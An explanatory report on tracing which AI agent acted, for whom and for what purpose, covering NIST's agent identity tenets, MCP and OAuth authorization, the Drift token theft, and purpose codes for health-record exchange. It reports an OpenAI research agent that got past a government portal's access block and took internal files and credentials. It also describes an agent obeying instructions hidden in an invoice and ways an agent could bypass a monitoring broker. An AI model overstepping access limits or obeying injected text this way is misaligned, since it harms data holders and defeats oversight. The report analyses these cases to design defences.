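According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that give access to a service. These figures don't measure traceability directly, because a company can give an agent its own identity but forget to name a sponsor, or trace a shared key to the one person who uses it. But when a dozen agents use the same key, its log entries alone cannot show which agent acted, so a sponsor field for each agent would not help much.

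The sponsor field may also become less effective as the number of identities grows. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 for every human identity. Most are probably ordinary programs and service accounts rather than agents, but if a company with that ratio named a sponsor for each, the average employee would be responsible for 144 of them, and few people would review that many carefully.

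### NIST's questions and design tenets

Booth and colleagues wrote their concept paper for NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. They asked for comments between February and April 2026, and several of their questions concern purpose. One is which metadata an agent's identity needs, and whether that metadata should be fixed or depend on the task. A company probably needs both fixed metadata for the purpose the agent was created for and changeable metadata for its task.

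Another question is "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" A third is how to make agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. Tamper-proofing would protect a log entry from later changes, but an agent could still log a false reason.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports on a conference session where Ryan Galluzzo, one of the paper's authors, said NIST had received around 650 responses by email. Galluzzo said NIST would begin with baseline requirements for identifying agents, distinguishing them from people and establishing delegation. The August blog post similarly calls for each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

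In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten, and plans demonstrations followed by a practice guide.

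An investigator could trace Agent A back to Dana, who launched it, and she could explain why she created it. She probably couldn't explain the bad $420 adjustment, and running the agent again might not help. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report found that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. This difficulty strengthens the case for recording what the agent was working on when it made the adjustment.

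### Answers from roles and directories

1. Which software is acting? A directory can give Agent A an identifier of its own. Shared keys defeat this, and Microsoft's Graph activity logs don't mark the identifier as an agent's.
2. For whom is it acting? The sponsor field leads to the person who answers for the agent, who may not be the person whose request it is handling.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? A role gives Agent A everything a clerk may do. An attribute rule can add the quarter and the $500 limit.
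4. Through what chain did its authority come? Role assignments don't include one, and a blueprint shows only which template an agent came from. *Overlaying Governance* requires a chain back to an authorised person, within one trust domain.
5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? The description can hold the reason as a note. An end date or a condition on the delegation can stop access when the task ends, if someone keeps it current.

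## The Model Context Protocol and permission to use tools

Even with a role, a sponsor and a directory entry, Agent A still needs a way to reach the ledger. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect the two. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The owner of a service writes one MCP server for it, and any AI application that supports the protocol can then list the service's functions, called tools, and use them. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that a growing share of them take actions.

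Agent A runs inside a host, the application that keeps the conversation, sends text to the language model and carries out the calls the model proposes. Much of what an investigator would want to know about a posting stays in the host.

### One posting, step by step

Suppose the ledger has an MCP server, and Agent A has read an invoice on which a supplier billed freight twice. Under the current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, the $420 correction takes six steps.

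| Step | What the ledger's server receives | What stays in the host |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The host asks which tools exist | Access token, request for the list | Dana's instruction |
| 2. The model reads the tool descriptions | Nothing | The instruction, the conversation, the invoice text |
| 3. The model proposes a call | Nothing | The proposed call and any reasoning behind it |
| 4. The host applies its approval rule | Nothing | Dana's click, or her earlier choice of "always allow" |
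| 5. The host sends the call | Access token with its scopes, tool name, arguments, name of the host application | Everything from steps 2 to 4 except the call itself |
| 6. The server checks the call, posts the adjustment and replies | Nothing new | The result, which joins the conversation |

The message in step 5 looks roughly like this:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: company-ledger
Authorization: Bearer <access token>
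MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: post_adjustment

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 17,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "post_adjustment",
    "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-2231", "amount_cents": 42000 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "finance-assistant", "version": "3.1"
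      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The token can be traced to Dana and carries the scopes, as in the earlier OAuth examples. The host application enters its own name in the "clientInfo" field and does not have to prove it. The message contains nothing about the reconciliation or the duplicate freight charge, and it does not show whether anyone approved the call.

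The omission is partly deliberate. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. Dana may have discussed salaries in the same chat, and the operator of a supplier database has no legitimate reason to read about them. A one-line description of the task would disclose far less, but the protocol has no standard field for that either.

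The server cannot reliably group Agent A's calls. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version removed sessions, so each request is independent. A server that needs continuity can issue a handle, a string that the model includes in later calls. The ledger could get a rough task identifier by offering an "open_reconciliation" tool that returns a handle and requiring that handle with every posting. However, the good and bad $420 adjustments would still carry the same handle.

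### The OAuth check and the host's prompt

Before sending the call for the posting, the host decides whether to ask Dana for permission. The ledger's server separately checks the OAuth token.

MCP makes the OAuth check optional. A server running on Dana's computer normally takes its credentials from that computer's settings instead. For remote servers, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules based on OAuth 2.1. The host must send the token with every request, and the server must refuse a token meant for another server. The server also may not pass the token on, so the ledger's server couldn't use Dana's token to query the supplier-records company.

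The set of scopes tends to grow during a task. Suppose Agent A starts with "invoices.read". When it first tries to post an adjustment, the server rejects the request and returns the name of the missing scope, "adjustments.write". The host should then request a new token with both scopes. If one invoice later needs a credit note, the host requests a token with those two scopes and "creditnotes.issue". Combining old and new scopes keeps Dana from losing a permission she still needs, but the procedure has no step for dropping "creditnotes.issue" once Agent A has issued the single credit note, so the next token will probably include it too.

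The Model Context Protocol leaves the design of the permission prompt to the host. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the host show the arguments before sending a sensitive one. Many hosts let the user allow a tool once or always.

If Dana reads the freight correction and chooses "always allow", her choice applies to the tool "post_adjustment", regardless of the invoice or the reason. The host can then send the second $420 adjustment, which was prompted by text hidden in an invoice, without asking her. The ledger receives two messages of the same form, so its operator cannot tell that Dana examined one and never saw the other.

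The host may have a record of this, since the protocol also recommends that hosts log tool use for audits. But that log is on Dana's laptop or with the host's vendor, and an investigator at the ledger would have to know to ask for it. Hosts may also base their prompts on annotations, which are labels describing how a tool behaves. Because the server supplies these labels, the protocol requires hosts to distrust any that come from a server they don't trust.

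A server can get part of the missing record by responding to a call with a request for more input, such as a form that reads "Confirm this adjustment and give a reason". The host returns the answer and repeats the call, and the ledger can log both. This seems like the most practical way to record a reason within the existing protocol, but it relies on the host to show Dana the form instead of letting the model complete it.

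### Which agent made the call

The token may not identify Agent A either, because MCP servers rely on the same OAuth client identifiers, which many agents may share. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, proposes that a trusted service, usually the agent platform's own control system, give each running agent an identifier to keep for its lifetime. The authorization server would put this identifier in the token's "act" field and could add the model's name. Under the draft, an agent instance can be a single task execution. If a platform started a new instance for every task, the ledger could therefore distinguish Agent A's reconciliation from its later work on travel expenses, although the identifier wouldn't describe either task.

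### Connections approved by the company

In the ordinary arrangement, each employee approves each MCP server individually. The company's identity provider, the service through which staff sign in to their applications, isn't involved in that approval and has no record of it. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant changes this. Okta, which sells identity software, markets the method as Cross App Access. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe four steps, which for Agent B's lookup would be:

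1. Dana signs in to the host through her company's identity provider, and the host receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The host sends that statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to supplier records. If company policy allows it, the provider issues a grant addressed to the other company's authorization server.
3. That server checks the grant, applies its own policy and issues an access token.
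4. The host calls the supplier-records server with the token.

The method works only if the supplier-records company already accepts sign-ins from Dana's identity provider. The grant might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-identity-provider",
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "supplier-records-authorization-server",
  "client_id": "finance-assistant",
  "resource": "supplier-records",
  "scope": "suppliers.read",
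  "jti": "grant-5521",
  "iat": 1791277200,
  "exp": 1791277500
}
```

The draft has no field for the task. Two companies could agree to put a purpose in the optional "authorization_details" field, but the draft doesn't define one. The "act" field is also optional, and Parecki and colleagues omit it from their own example of an AI agent. They leave open how a server should check an actor's identity, and they warn that a client might pair a valid user's token with an unrelated actor's token to exaggerate what the actor may do.

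The grant does add a central record of connections. The identity provider can log that Dana's host obtained "suppliers.read" at the supplier-records company at 09:00 on Tuesday. It takes no part in the tool calls that follow, so it cannot log which suppliers Agent B looked up. It also has only indirect control over those calls. In the draft's AI example, the grant expires within five minutes, but the access token obtained with it lasts 24 hours. If Dana's company withdrew her access at 09:10, the token could remain usable until the next morning unless the supplier-records company cancelled it. Identity providers may also let a host renew the grant without a new sign-in.

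The MCP project adopted the method as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which became stable in June 2026, according to WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026). The project's announcement lists Okta as the first supported identity provider, Anthropic's Claude applications and Visual Studio Code as hosts, and servers from companies including Atlassian, Figma and Linear. Under the extension, an administrator enables a server once, and employees get access according to their groups and roles, without a consent screen for each server.

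This is probably an improvement in most companies, because an administrator can apply one policy and employees are less likely to connect a personal account by mistake. But the administrator approves the connection before any particular task exists. The consent screen didn't record a task either, though it did show that Dana wanted the connection.

### What Agent2Agent's task identifiers record

If Agent B belonged to another company, Agent A might send it the work through Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. The receiving agent can create a task with its own identifier and a status such as "working" or "completed". Both agents could then log the same task identifier for the supplier lookup and use the status to tell when it ended. A second identifier groups related tasks.

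The identifier records that a piece of work exists and how far it has got. It doesn't establish that Dana wanted the work or what permissions it needs. Credentials are sent separately, so marking the lookup "completed" doesn't cancel the token Agent B used for it. The supplier-records server wouldn't receive the identifier unless someone built a way to pass it on.

### Authority that appears during the task

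Everything so far concerns access to tools and data that existed when the task began. An agent can also use a permitted tool to obtain something new, such as a rented server, an account or another agent, which may come with its own permissions. Suppose Dana allows Agent A to create a temporary workspace for matching invoices. The agent calls the right tool with a valid token, and the cloud provider returns a workspace whose built-in credential can also read the payroll, although nobody approved that access.

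Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, call this the post-fulfillment activation gap. In their example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only computer. The payment, price, OAuth scope and delivery receipt are in order, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and access to the outside network. They prove that a monitor limited to records of the transaction cannot reliably decide whether such a resource is safe to use, because identical records can accompany resources with different powers. Janssen makes the same kind of argument about ordinary logs.

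Spending limits don't solve this problem. An agent allowed one helper could sign up for four free ones under different names. An agent that returned a purchase would get its budget back, but the credential that came with the purchase might still work.

Zhu and Wang would hold every new resource in quarantine. Software called a broker receives the resource, and a second program reads the provider's own settings to find out what the resource can actually do. The broker then compares those powers with limits set for the task. The limits can cover combinations, for example allowing an agent to read sensitive data or to publish externally, but not both. If the resource passes, the agent gets a handle to it but never the credential, and the broker checks each later use. The limits may include a purpose, which makes purpose a condition of access, but someone still has to define it in terms a program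 can compare.

In tests, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Another 18 cases ran from MCP calls to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. Zhu and Wang fixed the cases in advance, so the results are good evidence that the software follows its rules but much weaker evidence that it would stop an agent looking for ways around them. The safety proofs also assume that every acquisition goes through the broker, which an agent could bypass by opening a free account through an unmonitored browser.

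Large cloud providers already enforce part of this idea. Amazon's cloud service requires one permission to launch a server and another to give that server a particular role. Dana's company could use that rule to keep payroll access out of Agent A's workspace, but it would need other controls for accounts and agents acquired elsewhere.

### MCP's answers to the five questions

1. Which software is acting? The token and the "clientInfo" field usually identify the host application or its platform. Neither reliably picks out Agent A.
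2. For whom is it acting? A remote server that uses OAuth can normally trace the token to Dana. A local server may have only whatever credential its computer supplies.
3. What may it do, and to which resource? Scopes set the broad permission. The tool name and arguments show the exact $420 posting, and the server can enforce the $500 limit if someone has programmed it to.
4. Through what chain did its authority come? A tool call has no required field for one. The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant records that Dana's company approved the host's access, but it may leave out the agents involved.
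5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? MCP has no field for either, and Dana's instruction stays in the host. Agent2Agent can show two cooperating agents whether a piece of work is finished, but the token doesn't depend on it.

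## Two security incidents and the records that were missing

Agent A's access to the ledger could go wrong in two ways. A thief could copy its token and export every invoice the company holds, using valid authority for the wrong purpose. Or the ledger could deny Agent A a record it needs for the reconciliation, and Agent A could find a way around the denial. It would then still be serving Dana's purpose, but without authority.

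In August 2025 thieves used tokens stolen from Drift, a chatbot service, to copy data from its customers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a research question broke into an Australian government statistics portal.

### The Drift tokens

Salesloft sells sales software, including the Drift chatbot that companies put on their websites. Many of its customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep records about their own customers, and Drift held the OAuth tokens for those connections. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm MWE.

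*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat-intelligence group, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves queried Salesforce as if they were Drift. They copied records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then searched the text for passwords and access keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

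Cloudflare (2025), a network company that used Drift to let website visitors contact its staff, published a detailed timeline of what the thieves did in its Salesforce system.

| Time (UTC) | Activity under Drift's credential |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in and listed every type of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Examined how support cases are structured and ran a first broad query on them |
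| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how staff handle cases, checked the limits on automated requests |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11 to 11:15 | Exported the text of the cases in under three and a half minutes, then deleted the export job |

A chatbot that passes on enquiries has little need to do any of this. Cloudflare did not publish a sample of Drift's ordinary requests, so this comparison relies on Cloudflare's description of Drift's job. Neither Cloudflare nor Google listed the tokens' scopes, so it is unclear how much of the access Drift needed.

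Customers had pasted credentials into some of the support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them.

### Four remedies for a stolen token

A better record of delegation would not have exposed the thieves. Janssen's four conditions for valid authority all appear to hold for the export on 17 August: Cloudflare had granted Drift access, nobody had yet revoked that access, it was still in force, and Salesforce treated the queries as covered by it. An accurate delegation chain would have run from Cloudflare through Salesloft to Drift, and it would have pointed investigators to Drift. This differs from the confused deputy problem because the thieves bypassed Drift instead of tricking it into doing something.

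One remedy is to bind the token to a key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the client's public key in the token, and the client must prove with each request or connection that it holds the matching private key. Someone who has copied only the token cannot do that. OAuth already has standards for key binding, which would probably have stopped the Drift thefts unless Salesloft had stored the private keys where the intruder could take them along with the tokens. Accepting an integration's requests only from known network addresses, as Cloudflare recommends, is simpler and has a similar effect. The thieves reached Cloudflare's Salesforce system from addresses at Amazon and DigitalOcean, which a list of Salesloft's own addresses would presumably have excluded.

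Narrower scopes would limit the damage no matter who held the token. If Drift's token had only allowed it to create new contacts, a thief could not have used it to read support cases. But some chatbots need to read cases to answer questions such as "what is happening with my ticket?", and a scope like "cases.read" can't restrict them to one customer's case.

The evidence here for shorter credential lifetimes is more mixed. Larsen and colleagues advise customers to set session timeouts, and Cloudflare now replaces its integrations' secrets every week. If the tokens left Salesloft by June, weekly replacement would have made them useless by August. If the thieves had instead obtained a valid token just before their first login at Cloudflare, weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of interrupting them, because the export finished about 109 hours into a 168-hour week. A faster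 thief could have finished in minutes. The thieves also took refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would probably not have kept them out.

The last candidate is a check against Drift's purpose. Suppose Salesforce had stored the line "lets website visitors contact Cloudflare's staff". The line alone would have changed nothing, since a thief who presents Drift's token gets Drift's stated purpose with it. Somebody would have to turn it into rules, for example:

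- Drift may create contacts.
- Drift may read a customer's case only while that customer is in a chat.
- Drift may not export records in bulk.

The first and third rules are ordinary permissions, which a company could set without recording a purpose. The second ties each reading to a piece of work in progress, which a scope can't do. It would have blocked the export even if Drift had a good reason to read cases. But Salesforce would have needed to confirm from an independent source that the chat was real, or the thieves could have invented one.

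Key binding looks like the best remedy here, with narrow permissions as a second barrier in case the thieves got the key. A written purpose would have been most useful to whoever was watching the logs. Listing every type of record was odd behaviour for a chatbot, and it happened four and a half days before the export. An analyst who knew what Drift was for could have cut it off then. Still, Cloudflare recommended an alert for large exports and logins from unfamiliar places, which needs no statement of purpose.

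### Finding everything Drift could reach

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two services, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice didn't mention any stolen tokens. Cloudflare learned on 23 August, six days after the export, that the theft affected it. It could still work out what had happened because deleting the export job had not removed the other logs.

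Finding the rest of Drift's connections was harder. Google's report of 26 August concerned Salesforce. Two days later, Google added that the thieves had also used Drift Email tokens to get into a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company with a register of Drift's connections, showing who had approved each one and why, could have revoked them all on the first day. That would have shortened the clean-up, but the thieves had already taken the support cases.

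### The agent at the Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and a website where researchers can look up aggregate Medicare statistics. The breach happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, which was still 18 June in the United States, according to documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

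OpenAI had given the agent a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The question was part of internal training and evaluation. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it draws such tasks from a broad collection of research questions to train models to find and interpret public information. The experimental model ran without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

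The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The Medicare portal also blocked its access to some information, but the agent got past the block. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

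OpenAI authorised the research, but nobody at Services Australia authorised access to the non-public files. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models used government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". The public record does not show who inside OpenAI was responsible for the run, whether a person or a program chose the question, or what the agent's instructions said about limits. OpenAI says its models are "supposed to" answer such questions from published statistics, which could describe a written instruction or only an expectation.

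In one of the other cases OpenAI disclosed, its agents retrieved configuration data and aggregate survey statistics from a reporting system of the Victorian Department of Health. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the department's own access policies.

### Eighty-three days without a notice

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in its stored records of training and evaluation runs. After its agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, the company reviewed what it described as billions of earlier runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The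 email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later.

Services Australia hadn't detected the breach, so the Australian government first learned of it from OpenAI, the company whose agent had committed it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. The published accounts don't describe what the portal's own logs contained.

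That company's first account was also wrong or at least incomplete on one point. The email of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The public record doesn't explain the difference. Investigators may have had all the necessary logs from the start but not finished reading them, since OpenAI was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. It put the cost of the review at more than $500,000 a day.

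### What a record of the task could have changed

A record of purpose would probably not have kept the agent out, because its purpose was harmless and never changed. If the portal had required a reason for the request, the agent could have truthfully answered "to research spending on skin medicines". A check that compared only the subject of the request with the subject of the task might then have approved the request.

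The task record would have needed limits, such as "use published statistics only" and "stop if a site refuses", as well as a goal. OpenAI could then have run software to look for agents that kept going after a refusal or wrote files to somebody else's server. Running that software during the training might have reduced the 54 days to hours, but it could have prevented the breach only if it had been able to halt the agent in time. OpenAI has since added monitoring and tighter network restrictions. The restrictions seem more dependable than the monitoring because they don't rely on anyone interpreting the agent's behaviour correctly.

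Delegation tokens would have done little at the portal, because an agent that gets around an access check never has to present one. A verified identifier on the agent's ordinary visits might have helped afterwards. If the portal's logs had included "OpenAI, evaluation run 7781", Services Australia would have known whom to call, provided someone there had noticed the breach, but a faster call would not have undone the access. The portal correctly refused the agent access but could not enforce the refusal, and the responsible minister has asked for the data to move to a better-protected government platform.

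Ending an agent's authority when its task ends, as the mission proposals would do, wouldn't have helped in either incident. Drift's job was permanent, and the OpenAI agent broke into the portal during its task.

### The five questions in both incidents

| Question | Drift tokens at Cloudflare | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which software is acting? | The credential identified Drift. Unfamiliar network addresses and program names were the signs that someone else was using it. | OpenAI could trace the activity to its own model. What the portal recorded is unpublished. |
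| 2. For whom is it acting? | Apparently for Cloudflare, through Salesloft. In fact it was acting for the thieves. | OpenAI. The public record names no responsible employee. |
| 3. What may it do, and to which resource? | The token allowed a bulk export of support cases. Its scopes are unpublished. | It could use the public statistics, but not the internal files. |
| 4. Through what chain did its authority come? | From Cloudflare to Salesloft's Drift integration. The chain was genuine and gave no sign of the theft. | OpenAI assigned the task. No chain led to the internal files, because nobody had granted access to them. |
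| 5. Why was the agent created, and is that task still live? | To let website visitors contact staff. Nothing tied the token to a live chat. | To answer a research question during training and evaluation. The task was live when the breach happened. |

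## Health records: requests that must state a purpose

On the main US networks for exchanging medical records, a request has to state a purpose, such as treatment or payment. In the early 2000s, database researchers worked out how a system could store the permitted uses of each record and compare them with a request's stated purpose.

### A database that asks for a reason

*Hippocratic Databases* (Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues, 2002) proposed storing personal information with the purposes the person had agreed to, and attaching a purpose to every query. In the paper's example, Alice lets an online bookseller use her data only to complete her purchase, while Bob also agrees to book recommendations. A query tagged "recommendations" would return Bob's orders but not Alice's. The database would also delete each order when its last purpose expired, after one month for Alice and ten years for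 Bob.

The design has three checks:

1. Before a query runs, the database checks that the user may claim the stated purpose and that the purpose covers the requested fields. Mallory, a dishonest employee in customer service, tags a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers. The database refuses, because only the billing program may read them for that purpose.
2. While the query runs, the database hides the records of anyone who didn't agree to the purpose.
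3. Before returning the results, the database compares the query with past queries by that kind of user for that purpose. Mallory now asks for every customer's email address. Customer service needs those addresses to answer questions about orders, so the first two checks allow it. But its staff normally look up unfinished orders, and fewer than 1,000 records a day, so the third check flags the query.

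Only the third check looks for evidence that a stated purpose is false. Agrawal and colleagues sketched a design but did not present a working system, so it is unclear how often the check would catch someone like Mallory or interrupt an honest colleague.

### The purpose tree

Byun and Li, in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, gave the comparison an exact rule. They arrange purposes in a tree, with the most general at the top. A tree for the supplier records that Agent B looks up might be:

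```
General
├── Finance
│   ├── Reconciliation
│   ├── Tax reporting
│   └── Credit checks
└── Marketing
    ├── Email offers
    └── Phone offers
```

Each piece of data has an intended purpose, which consists of a set of allowed purposes A and a set of prohibited purposes P. Each request has an access purpose p. The rule is:

```
allow the request  ⟺  p is in A↓ − P↕
```

Here A↓ means the purposes in A and everything below them in the tree. P↕ means the purposes in P and everything above or below them. Suppose a supplier agrees that the company may use its bank details for finance, except for credit checks:

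```
A  = {Finance}         A↓ = {Finance, Reconciliation, Tax reporting, Credit checks}
P  = {Credit checks}   P↕ = {Credit checks, Finance, General}

A↓ − P↕ = {Reconciliation, Tax reporting}
```

Agent B may read the bank details for "Reconciliation" but not for "Email offers". A request labelled "Finance" also fails, even though the supplier allowed finance, because that label would include credit checks, which are prohibited. Every requester must therefore give a more specific purpose than "Finance".

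The database still has to determine the purpose, p. Byun and Li consider three methods. The database can ask the user, which is easy but requires "complete trust" in the answer. It can register each program with a fixed purpose, which works for a program with one narrow job but not for one that uses data in several ways, as most agents would. Or it can infer the purpose from the circumstances, such as a shipping clerk looking up an address during office hours, but this is hard to do both accurately and quickly.

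In Byun and Li's approach, the user states a purpose and the system checks it against the user's role, so it rejects a marketing clerk's claim to be reconciling invoices. But an accountant whose role covers both reconciliation and credit checks can still run a credit check and call it reconciliation. Later researchers tried to address this by judging whether a person's actions make sense as a plan for the stated purpose.

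The comparison also became part of XACML, a standard language for writing access rules. OASIS's *XACML v3.0 Privacy Policy Profile Version 1.0* (2015) defines one attribute for an organisation's purpose in collecting data and another for the purpose of a request. Its sample rule denies access unless the two match, so a request without a purpose fails. The profile doesn't specify how to verify the purpose of a request.

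### Purpose codes in TEFCA

The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) is a US government-backed arrangement that connects health information networks. Suppose Dana sees a new cardiologist, whose clinic wants her records from a hospital in another state. The clinic's software sends a query through its network to the hospital's network, and the hospital's system returns the documents. The Sequoia Project (2026), the organisation that runs TEFCA under a federal contract, counted more than 889 million documents shared between December 2023 and March 2026, about 415 million of them in the last three months.

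Every query must carry a code for its purpose. The Sequoia Project's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP): Exchange Purposes (XPs)* (2026), in force since August, makes sending a code "an attestation" that the request complies with the framework and the law, so the clinic itself asserts the purpose. The code also determines whether the hospital must answer.

| Code | Purpose | Must the record holder reply? | May it charge a fee? |
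|---|---|---|---|
| T-TRTMNT | Treatment, for organisations that have passed vetting | Yes, if it is a health care provider or acts for one | No |
| T-TREAT | Treatment | No, but it should | No |
| T-IAS | Patients' access to their own records | Yes | No |
| T-PYMNT | Payment | No | Yes |
| T-HCO | Health care operations, such as quality reviews | No, but it should | Yes |
| T-PH | Public health | No, but it should | Yes |
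| T-GOVDTRM-SSD | Social Security disability decisions | Yes, if it has joined that programme | The government pays a set rate |

The duty to reply has exceptions, for instance where a law forbids the disclosure. Some purposes have narrower codes beneath them, and the requester must use a narrower code where one fits, much as in Byun and Li's tree.

The codes are still broad. "Treatment" doesn't distinguish a heart condition from a sprained ankle. By default, a required reply contains at least the parts of a standard national set of health data that the hospital holds, so a clinic treating either condition could receive much the same file.

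The codes also create an incentive to lie. In the database designs, a stated purpose mostly limits what the requester gets. In TEFCA, T-TRTMNT entitles the requester to a free reply, whereas a requester who honestly states "payment" may be charged or get no reply. The list has no code for finding people who might join a lawsuit. A lawyer could get records under T-IAS only through an existing client who agrees to obtain them and pass them on.

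### Who checks the code

TEFCA vets organisations before they may use T-TRTMNT. *What Makes TEFCA Different*, from ASTP, the US health department's technology office, says this vetting was added in late 2024 because the exchange is automated, so participants need more trust in advance.

The Sequoia Project's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP): Exchange Purpose (XP) Vetting Process* (2026) describes the current process. The applicant's network submits its details to all the other networks, which have at least five business days to object. If they object and can't settle the matter, the networks vote. Unless the vote is unanimous, the applicant stays on hold, and its network may ask the federal office to decide.

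The main evidence is a document from the past 90 days showing that the applicant took part in a standard electronic billing transaction. Until the end of 2026, a listing in a government directory of providers also counts, but in that case the other networks get at least 40 business days to object. Billing evidence seems harder to fake than a website or an address, but the accepted documents vary in strength because they include an enquiry about whether a patient has insurance as well as a claim for payment.

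This process tests whether the applicant treats patients, but not whether a given request is for treating the patient whose records it seeks. An applicant whose system isn't an electronic health record must describe what triggers its queries. That comes closer to testing the purpose of each request, but the applicant gives the description only once, when it applies. Objections typically can't be based on what an applicant later does with the records, either. A clinic that treats patients but also sells records could therefore pass.

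Under the rules, a clinic may have another organisation send queries for it if the two have a written agreement and the clinic has filed a notice authorising those queries. That organisation may delegate further under another written agreement. Each use of a code must meet the requirements that apply to both the delegate and the clinic, so a software company acting as a delegate can't send queries for a purpose that its client isn't allowed to use.

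### Epic and Particle Health

Epic sells the electronic record systems that many US hospitals use. Particle Health is a start-up that helps other companies retrieve records. In 2024 Epic complained to Carequality, an older exchange framework with similar rules, that some of Particle's customers were falsely giving treatment as the purpose of their requests. Carequality imposed a corrective plan on Particle.

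Particle sued Epic that September, arguing that Epic had used its market share to crush competition in tools for health insurers, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). A federal judge dismissed five of Particle's nine claims in September 2025, leaving three antitrust claims and one of interference with a contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic to face key antitrust claims in ongoing lawsuit* reports that both companies welcomed the ruling. Epic pointed out that the court had called Carequality's plan "entirely reasonable", and Particle's chief executive noted that the core monopoly claims had survived.

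Both sides could be partly right. Epic had good reason to question a doubtful treatment claim, since its customers' patients bore the risk. But if Epic also competes with the company making the request, it can gain from rejecting the claim, so its check is harder to trust than one by a party with no stake in the result.

### The lawsuit against Health Gorilla

On 13 January 2026, Epic and four health care organisations sued Health Gorilla, which operates one of TEFCA's networks, and several other companies and individuals. Epic (2026) alleges that the defendants improperly obtained nearly 300,000 records from organisations that use its software, and an unknown number from others, including the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to the complaint, they gave treatment as the purpose of their requests, then used the records for other purposes, including marketing them to lawyers seeking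 claimants for mass lawsuits. The complaint also describes shell companies, fictitious websites and sham provider numbers.

The defendants have responded in different ways.

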